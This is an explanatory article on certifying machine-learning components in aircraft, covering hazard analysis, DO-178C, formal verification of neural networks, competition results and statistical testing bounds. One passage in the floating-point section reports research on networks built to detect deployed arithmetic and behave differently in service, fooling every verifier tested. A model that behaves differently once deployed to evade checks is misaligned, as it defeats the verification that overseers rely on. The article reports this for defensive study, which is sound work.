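# Certifying machine learning systems that can be tested but not proved correct

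## What certification requires and why learned components do not meet it

Certification is a decision by an independent authority that a system meets its safety requirements. Airliners, trains and many medical devices need some form of it before they enter service. For software, the evidence has traditionally relied on people having written the program, so that an engineer can explain why each instruction is there. When part of a system is a machine learning (ML) component, engineers fit that part's behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand, so they cannot give this explanation. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe this as a shift from deduction, where programmers write the rules that govern a system, to induction, where a training algorithm derives them from examples.

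Aviation regulators have so far limited themselves to components that stop learning before they enter service. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, call such a model static, meaning that its parameters and structure stay fixed in use and any improvement is released as a new static model. The regulator can therefore examine a fixed model, but it is hard to decide what to check it against.

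The running example here is a camera-based runway detector. A camera on the aircraft sends images to a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. The network outputs whether a runway is in view and where it is, and other equipment on board uses this output during landing.

### From a hazard to a permitted failure probability

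Before examining the network, safety engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if the network failed. The industry documents ARP4761, on safety assessment, and ARP4754, on the development of aircraft and their systems, set out the procedure. (Most research papers cite edition A of ARP4754; SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) concerns the newer edition B.) *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the steps. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and rate the severity of the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. This severity rating determines the permitted probability of the failure. The rating and any protection offered by the rest of the system together determine the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how strictly developers must work.

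| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
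| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large transport aeroplanes. Each is an order-of-magnitude average, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the failure over the life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. The limit for catastrophic failures means that such a failure should not happen even once in the life of the fleet. Regardless of probability, designers must also assume that any single element can fail on any flight, and no such failure may be catastrophic. So a single network cannot be an aircraft's only protection against a crash, however good its test record.

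*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) applies the procedure to vision-based landing. Its notional hazard analysis classifies a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic and a wrong latitude as hazardous. Failure to detect the runway is only major, because the detection network does not operate the controls, and conventional subsystems bound and monitor its output. The network is therefore assigned level C, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

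The figure is less strict than it looks beside the FAA's per-hour scale. With one approach per flight, 10⁻⁴ per approach equals 10⁻⁵ per hour only if flights average ten hours. The rating also covers only one failure mode, failing to detect a runway. The FAA counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures, so mistaking a motorway for a runway would need its own entry, perhaps in a more severe class.

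### What developers owe under DO-178C

According to the FAA, development work is graded because testing and inspection can't catch every design error in a complex system. Engineers used to rely on exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and for simple systems they still can. In a complex system, they can't enumerate all the states, or there would be too many tests to run. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

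This work consists of validation, which checks that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification, which checks that the design meets them. For the detector, validation means checking whether finding the runway from a certain distance in daylight is what the landing system needs, and verification means checking whether the detector does it. ML engineers use "validation data" differently, to mean the examples with which they tune a model during development.

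The key document for software is DO-178C, published in December 2011. By then, compliance with its predecessor had been the main way to win approval for software on commercial aeroplanes for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. DO-178C relies centrally on tracing, which means that developers must link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. All code must also trace back to a requirement. Developers can therefore find both functions they forgot to build and functions nobody asked for. They also measure structural coverage to see which parts of the code the tests have exercised. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every condition that contributes to a decision in the program.

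None of this measures a failure rate. Rushby points out in *What Is S/W Assurance?* that the target for flight control software is a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, yet the evidence is all about correctness, and stronger claims simply require more of it. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) offers one answer, building on an idea of Littlewood's. A program has some probability of being perfect, meaning that it never fails. The probability that it is imperfect is therefore an upper bound on its probability of failure, and verification can plausibly lower that bound.

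This argument does not help certify a runway detector, which will miss some runways even if its engineers make no mistakes. Delseny and colleagues point out that software standards deal with systematic errors, which a design change can remove, while an ML model also makes random ones. They suggest that the specification should therefore state the model's acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

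### How learned weights break the trace

Durand and colleagues give several reasons why the trace fails for a network. The network may contain millions of weights, and different subsets of them matter for different images, so nobody can follow the influence of a single weight. The weights' values derive from the training data, rather than from physics or requirements as in a conventional flight controller, so a trace would have to run through that data. The intermediate layers do not help either, since what they compute rarely corresponds to anything an engineer would name.

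Losing the ability to trace an implementation back to its requirements is arguably worse than losing the ability to trace requirements forward to the implementation. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that training can introduce unintended behaviour, for instance through mislabelled images, and that the usual assurance activities can neither measure nor prevent it. A reviewer can find an unrequested function in the code of ordinary software, but in a network it is spread over the same weights that produce the intended behaviour.

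Structural coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, so an untested branch shows up as a gap in coverage. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic whether the image shows a clear runway, a foggy one or a car park. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% structural coverage.

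The gap is limited to the learned parameters, which lack a justification. The program that carries out the arithmetic on board is conventional software, and Delseny and colleagues leave it to the existing standards, though they warn about rounding and memory. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from 2021, was the industry's first step towards a standard for justifying the parameters. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for that standard, ED-324, but EUROCAE now lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

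### Three obstacles to proof

An applicant who cannot justify the weights one by one can still try to establish what the finished network does, either by formal proof or by testing. A formal proof shows mathematically that the component meets a specification for every input in a stated set. The specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for each input. Testing means running the component on sampled, simulated or real cases to estimate how often it fails. Proof already has a place in conventional avionics. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that two companies used it for checks they had previously done by testing, and saved time on repeated work. Applying proof to the runway detector raises three separate difficulties, and solving one does not solve the others.

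**Nobody can fully specify what a runway looks like in pixels.** Vidot and colleagues, two of whom work at Airbus, argue that neither text nor modelling techniques can capture every way a runway may look across sensors, weather and light. Delseny and colleagues show the same problem with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but "person" is defined as "human", which needs a definition too. Natural language always has this weakness, but the distance between the word and the data, a grid of brightness values, is unusually large here. Engineers therefore let the training images complete the specification, so anything missing from the images is also missing from the requirements.

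Researchers can still prove a weaker property, usually local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for an image x and for every image x′ within a small distance of it. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe object in *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that this definition doesn't refer to the correct answer. A detector that mistakes a taxiway for a runway still meets the definition if it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

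**The specification exists, but the proof takes too much computation.** The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, worked out its advice in advance and stored it in a large table that scores each possible manoeuvre according to the other aircraft's position and speed. Researchers then trained small networks to copy the table in far less memory, so anyone can check a network's output against the table. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar case, Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, in which a compact network replaces a slow algorithm that can serve as the reference.

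Even with a reference to check against, a proof may take too much computing time. Proof tools have succeeded on ACAS Xu, whose networks are small and take only a few numbers as input. These tools turn the network into logical formulas or systems of equations that grow with the number of weights, and Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that the tools could not handle realistic aerospace models. They might therefore fail on a camera network even if somebody found a definition of a runway.

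**The proof holds only for a model of the world.** A theorem about the collision-avoidance network describes only how the network responds to the numbers it receives. If a sensor measures the distance wrongly, or the other pilot turns in a way the table's designers did not foresee, the aircraft may collide even though the theorem is true. The problem is worse with cameras. Durand and colleagues observe that most proofs about image networks cover noise in individual pixels, which is a fair model of some sensor errors, but not changes in brightness, saturation or scale. Methods that do cover such changes either alter the training process or need a full mathematical model of how a scene becomes an image. A proof that relies on such a model accounts for worn runway paint and standing water only as far as someone has included them in the model.

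### From error on a dataset to failures in the air

Measurement avoids the problem of defining a runway in general, since people can label each test image by eye. But it requires an operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions engineers design the component for, such as place, weather, time of day and type of runway. Durand and colleagues want the ODD to list these conditions exhaustively and give their expected proportions. A proof needs only the boundaries of the domain, but a failure probability also depends on the proportions. For example, if a detector fails only in low sun, its failure probability depends on how often it will operate in low sun.

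Delseny and colleagues set out the fullest early agenda for this problem in a white paper from a working group of aerospace, rail and car companies within DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme. They list seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Two items under probabilistic assessment are central to the experimental route. Challenge 1.4 is to link probabilities measured on datasets to the real environment, so that they can serve as safety indicators. Challenge 1.5 is to find tractable methods of assessing the error in operation from the error observed on data.

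To show why 1.5 is hard, the white paper takes a classical result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error in operation is no larger than the error on the training data plus a margin δ, where

δ ≤ C₁√(VC/N) + C₂√(log(1/ε)/N).

Here N is the number of training examples, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and VC measures the flexibility of the family of models. For one small network in the white paper, VC is its number of parameters, 301. For a deep network with VC = 10⁵ and a margin δ of 10⁻⁵, the same size as the FAA's limit for a major failure, N must be about VC/δ² = 10⁵/10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹⁵, leaving the constants aside. A camera taking ten pictures a second would need about three million years to collect that many examples.

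That number is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the bound has to hold for every network the training might have produced and starts from the error on the training data. A tester who freezes one network and runs it on fresh images avoids both conditions and needs far fewer images. But both calculations assume that the examples are independent and drawn from the same distribution as real operation. More data does not make that assumption true, so 1.4 looks like the harder of the two.

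Another difficulty is that ML engineers count errors per image, while safety engineers count failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues convert one into the other for a pedestrian detector that errs once in a thousand cases. In a city, with one obstacle a minute, it fails 60 × 10⁻³ = 0.06 times an hour. That is sixty times its failure rate in the countryside, where it meets one obstacle an hour and fails 0.001 times an hour.

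For the runway detector, the conversion depends on how its errors cluster. Suppose it misses 1% of images and processes a hundred during an approach. If the misses were independent, it would practically never miss all hundred. If low sun causes the misses, they cluster in the same approaches, and the same 1% error per image could leave as many as one approach in a hundred without a single detection, which is a hundred times the permitted rate of 10⁻⁴.

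Some errors are also more serious than others. A pedestrian detector that misses a person may cause a death, while one that detects a person who isn't there causes needless braking. Delseny and colleagues note that the usual training objectives treat these two errors the same.

Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers published between January 2015 and September 2020, with a focus on transport. They grouped the papers under robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and direct proposals for certification. They found that these topics were "mainly studied separately" and that no method amounted to certification in the usual sense. The separation matters because an applicant has to show that a single system is safe, and cannot do so with a robustness proof for one network and an uncertainty estimate for another.

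### Positions on what should count

Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe take the strictest view, that only proof corresponds to what certification has meant for software. They reject the estimates of a chosen measure that machine learning researchers also call certification, writing that for a program in a critical system these "do not work here at all". Among certified robustness methods, they accept only those that are both deterministic and complete, meaning that a failed check guarantees that a counterexample exists. Even with these methods, the share of images for which a guarantee holds is far below the near-100% figures that engineers expect of technical systems. They conclude that certification in the classical sense is generally impossible today, and they recommend audits, which are structured checks of the data, the model and the development process, as the step that is feasible now.

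A guarantee of stability does not guarantee safety. Classical certification does not prove software correct for all inputs either. The FAA turned to development assurance because nobody could test complex systems completely, and it asks only for adequate confidence that developers have removed errors. Developers can still trace each line of ordinary software to a requirement, which they cannot do for the learned weights of a network.

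Durand and colleagues argue that black-box statistics can be enough. Engineers would not examine the network's internals, just as they don't when they qualify hardware. Instead, they would estimate its failure probability over the operational design domain (ODD) with data its developers have never seen. Durand and colleagues pair the estimate with a disciplined development process, and they acknowledge that the European regulator, EASA, considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient.

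A third view is that only the safeguards around the component need certifying, because simple monitors and a trusted fallback can catch its errors. Delseny and colleagues come close to this view for cases where the model's uncertainty is well above the risk the system may carry. They argue that stricter development of the model is then irrelevant, and that the system needs an independent means of filtering the model's errors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because the ML component is part of a larger system, and at first it will not accept any ML component containing items at level A or B.

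## What can be proved about a trained neural network

A proof about a neural network N settles whether every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y. Engineers choose both sets. For the runway detector, X could contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most one brightness level in each pixel, and Y could contain every output that reports a runway. For a collision-avoidance network, X could contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y could contain every output that advises a turn.

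A verification tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the tool finds one, the property is false and engineers have a specific case to study. If it proves that none exists, the property is true. It may also run out of time or stop without an answer.

A method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any given property holds. An incomplete method may waste effort by raising false alarms, but an unsound one can approve a dangerous network. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, looked at which proof tools the avionics industry uses for conventional software and concluded that such tools need to be automatic and sound, including for the rounded arithmetic of real computers.

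### Exact solvers

The simplest networks to analyse use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and outputs h = max(0, z). The neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. If engineers knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard algorithms could search for a counterexample quickly. But a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

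Exact solvers work through these patterns without listing them all. In mixed-integer programming, each neuron gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such switches can represent nearly any operation made of straight-line pieces. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u, four inequalities describe a ReLU exactly:

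h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver combines these inequalities for every neuron with the description of X and the condition that the output lies outside Y. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve. If this looser problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, tries its switch at 0 and at 1, and repeats the procedure on both branches.

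Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with a specialised procedure for arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an SMT solver for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. The solver keeps separate variables for z and h and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). It first repairs values that are out of bounds, then repairs neurons where h still differs from max(0, z). It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only if five repairs have not fixed it. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

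### Bound propagation and a small example

Bound propagation postpones the case analysis. The tool passes a whole range of inputs through the network and computes, layer by layer, limits that always enclose the true values. If the limits on the output lie within Y, the property holds, so the method is sound. It is incomplete because the limits may also enclose many values that the network cannot produce from those inputs.

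Interval arithmetic, the crudest form of bound propagation, can fail to prove a requirement that a network satisfies. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and output y = h₁ − h₂, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5. The neurons are identical, so y is always 0. But interval arithmetic shows only that h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], and therefore that y lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. Reaching the upper limit of 1 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, which no input can produce. Interval arithmetic includes this case because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x.

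Splitting the input range recovers some of that information. If x lies in [0, 0.5], both neurons' values do too, and if x lies in [0.5, 1], both values lie in [0.5, 1]. In either case y lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.5.

A tighter requirement takes more pieces to prove. On a piece of width w the limits are [−w, w], so it takes ten pieces to prove y ≤ 0.1 and a thousand to prove y ≤ 0.001. The bound y ≤ 0 is true, but no finite number of pieces can prove it. Each additional input also multiplies the number of pieces. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, and just halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷².

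Better tools therefore store limits as formulas in x instead of plain numbers. In the example, they record h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and find y = x − x = 0 without splitting anything. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the range includes ReLU's bend at zero, so the tool has to enclose the function between two straight lines, for example 0.5x ≤ h ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which gives −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. Splitting at the bend removes the error, because both neurons are active on one side and inactive on the other, so y = 0 on both.

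A tool that keeps splitting neurons in this way, and keeps each split as a constraint, can eventually settle any question about a ReLU network. In the worst case, it must check the same 2ⁿ patterns as an exact solver. In practice the two families have merged, since exact solvers use bounds to discard branches and bound-propagation tools sometimes use a mixed-integer solver on small networks.

### Why no method is fast on every network

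Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a ReLU network can imitate a well-known hard puzzle. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses, each naming three yes-or-no conditions, and asks whether some assignment of yes and no satisfies at least one condition in every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

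equals 1 when a clause is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. A network can compute this for each of m clauses and add up the results. Its output can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach m would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Network verification belongs to that class too, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

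Unless P equals NP, every exact method will be slow on some networks. Only experiments can show whether these include the networks engineers want to certify.

### From ACAS Xu in 2017 to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes in total, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the lookup table. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side. Each also has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, while earlier tools had handled networks of 10 to 20 neurons. Developers of the table-based system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these can't rule out an error between the tested points.

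| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved on 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved on 1 network; counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved on 42 networks | 11 hours |
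| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | Proved on 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | Ran out of time | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left advisory: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | Counterexample on 1 network | 11 hours |
| Three more checks of consistent advice in a given region | Each proved on 1 network | 83 hours |

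The counterexamples were as useful as the proofs. One was an input on which a network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown signs of this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the requirement. None of the ten properties states that the two aircraft avoid a collision, which would take a proof about the whole closed loop of network, pilot and aircraft.

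The same networks are now an easy test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest whose organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. The contest included 186 questions about ACAS Xu and allowed just under two minutes for each. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track.

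| Networks | Adjustable parameters | Input values | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of remaining life for aircraft equipment | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
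| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The last column gives the best tool's count in every row except the one for transformers. That row gives the winner's count of 123 proofs out of 200 questions, which is safer than the 200 proofs reported by a tool called ACT. ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere in the contest, and the contest had little chance of catching a false proof on this benchmark because its designers had removed images with known counterexamples.

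These results supersede the 2023 judgement by Durand and colleagues that proof tools could not handle networks of realistic size. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The tools settled every question about VGG16 but failed on many about transformers with less than a thousandth of its parameters. The VGG16 questions allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and a small enough set X leaves few neurons in doubt. Transformers multiply values together and use curved functions that are hard to bound tightly with straight lines. The contest also includes a cut-down object detector for images 52 pixels wide, which is closer to a runway detector than a classifier is. For 66 of 72 images, the winner proved that at least one predicted box still finds the object when the pixels change slightly.

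The tools contain errors. Eight of the thirteen produced at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, including one from the winner. The tool with the most errors had 955, and a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples may have caused most of them. A false proof is harder to detect, because the organisers notice it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property. Some benchmarks now contain hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that a separate program can check, so that an authority would not need to trust the tool.

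### Proving part of a specification

Nobody can define the right answer for every runway image, but for some components engineers can define properties that any right answer must have. For example, the developers of a network that estimates an aircraft's stopping distance may have no exact formula for it, but they can still require that a brake in worse condition never shortens the estimate. This property, called monotonicity, means that N(x′) ≥ N(x) whenever x′ is at least as large as x in the chosen inputs and equal in the others. A solver checks it by taking two copies of the network and searching for a pair of inputs that violates it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) formulates this search as a mixed-integer problem.

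In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to an estimator of aircraft braking distance. They chose monotonicity partly because they expect that future rules may require formal proof of it. Their method calculates lower and upper limits on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails and narrows them step by step, rather than stopping at the first counterexample. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a thesis written jointly with Airbus, uses the same approach. The algorithm divides the input space into pieces. A piece with no violations counts as monotone, a piece with nothing but violations counts towards the lower limit, and a mixed piece counts only towards the upper limit until the algorithm divides it further.

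An engineer can use such a result to decide where the network needs a safeguard or more training. It isn't a failure probability, because it gives equal weight to equal volumes of input space, and a region with 1% of the volume might contain a fifth of all landings. Monotonicity is also a much weaker property than correctness, since an estimator that always answered 500 metres would pass the check.

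Ordinary training doesn't reliably make a network monotone. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Developers can instead build monotonicity in by allowing only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. The resulting network needs no separate proof of monotonicity, but it may fit the data less well than an unrestricted one. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that these restrictions can limit what a network can represent, and proposes a richer design that stays monotone.

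### Small pixel changes, fog and glare

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for a photograph and for every image very close to it. Closeness is usually defined by a limit on how far each pixel's value may change. Local robustness does not require the answer to be correct, but engineers can partly address this by labelling the photograph themselves. If the network's answer matches the label, the proof shows that the network is right on that photograph and on every image within the limit, but it gives no information about photographs outside it.

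A proof that covers only small changes to each pixel also doesn't cover weather. Suppose dark tarmac has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, and thin fog mixes in 30% of a uniform grey of 200. The new brightness is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102, a change of 42 levels. For the competition's image classifiers that were trained to be robust, the limit is one, two or eight levels. Raising it to 42 would not help, because the proof would then have to cover images in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions until the runway's outline disappears, and no detector could be right on all of those.

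Developers can train a network so that proofs about it succeed more often, but this lowers its ordinary accuracy, even for small limits. Ladner and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With a limit of two levels, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a tool could prove robustness for 66.0%. With a limit of eight levels, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5%. This coverage is too low to show that a runway detector meets a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

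Researchers have responded by describing realistic changes directly, as semantic perturbations. The fog above turns the image x into (1 − t)x + t·c, where c is a uniform grey image and the single number t is the share of grey. Engineers can add this formula as an extra layer in front of the detector and seek a proof that covers every t from 0 to 0.3. The set X then has one dimension instead of thousands, and it contains only images that this kind of fog can produce.

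*veriFIRE* (2026) describes an industrial use of this idea in a network that detects wildfires. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for optical blur, but it was too complicated for the proof tool. The developers therefore trained a second network to imitate the formula from four numbers (two for position, one for the blur's spread and one for the target's intensity) and placed it in front of the detector. They judged its error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes checks on two driving networks under changes such as motion blur. The checks took less than a second. Both networks had passed without the blur, but one broke a requirement when it was included.

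For a runway, changes of viewpoint may be the most relevant. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses homographies, the distortions of a flat surface seen from different positions. But the camera movements in existing benchmarks can be tiny. In one competition benchmark on indoor scenes, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers in about a seventh of a microsecond. The benchmark describes each movement by the lowest and highest value of every pixel, which again allows many images that no camera would record.

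These proofs, too, hold only for the change as modelled. Real fog thickens with distance, but the formula above applies the same fog to the whole image. A proof that uses a network to imitate blur covers only the blur that network can generate. Empirical testing is needed to determine whether a model resembles real weather closely enough.

### The program that actually flies

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and different processors may add in different orders. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs on which such errors led two verifiers to give false guarantees.

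In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extended the attack with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently once deployed. These networks misled every verifier tested. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, where the limits enclose the exact output, from practical soundness, where they enclose the output of the deployed program. A proof about real numbers can't rule out this kind of attack, but an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident, so the results don't show that typical proofs are wrong in practice.

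Urban and Miné point out that under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, a check of source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too. Aircraft developers can close that gap with CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source. Neural networks often go through a more drastic change than compilation when engineers quantize them, storing weights and intermediate values with fewer digits to save memory and power. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that quantization can move an input near a decision boundary to the other side and void a guarantee proved for the original network.

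One way to keep the guarantee is to leave a margin. If one proof shows that the exact output never exceeds c − e, and another shows that the deployed output never differs from the exact output by more than e, then the deployed output never exceeds c. In the two-neuron example, a proof that y ≤ 0.5 and a rounding error of at most 0.01 guarantee that the deployed output is at most 0.51. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with rounding errors, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) deals with quantization errors.

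Tools can also analyse rounded arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) includes the number format in the verification problem because no real computer works with full precision. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Its developers don't promise this for graphics processors, which they rely on for large networks.

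Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness, and *Lazy Arithmetic* calls the existing remedies far too inefficient for practical use. The extra computation is feasible for small networks such as those of ACAS Xu. In an image network with millions of parameters, worst-case rounding errors can accumulate across layers until they exceed the margin. Engineers would also have to repeat the analysis whenever they changed the processor or the number format.

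## What a test campaign can show about the probability of failure

No proof covers everything a runway detector has to get right, so its developers must also run it and count failures. Suppose they freeze the network and try it on n approaches, picked at random from those it will meet in service, and it fails on none. Call the unknown probability of failure on one approach p. If the approaches are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance is

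p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

This value is the 95% confidence bound. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

For the detector's limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach, the exact formula gives 29,956 failure-free approaches. A small airline could manage that. Durand and colleagues report that Xwing Air, the cargo carrier whose airports their detector was trained on, makes more than 400 flights a week. Its fleet could record enough approaches in about 75 weeks while pilots landed as usual. The FAA's limits per flight hour soon become much harder to reach:

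| Limit per hour | Hours needed with no failure | One aircraft, flying day and night | 1,000 aircraft | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days | 474,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years | 4.7 billion |

A 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the campaign would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that this particular detector meets its limit.

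A detector that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 approaches without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need either a detector whose failure probability is far below the limit or a test plan that allows some failures.

With one failure, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which is about 4.74/n. The detector would need about 47,400 approaches instead of 29,956. Developers must choose the plan before testing. If they aim for zero failures, see one, and then extend the campaign to 47,400, they get two chances to pass, and a detector exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of about 7.6% instead of 5%.

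### Why testing alone cannot reach 10⁻⁹

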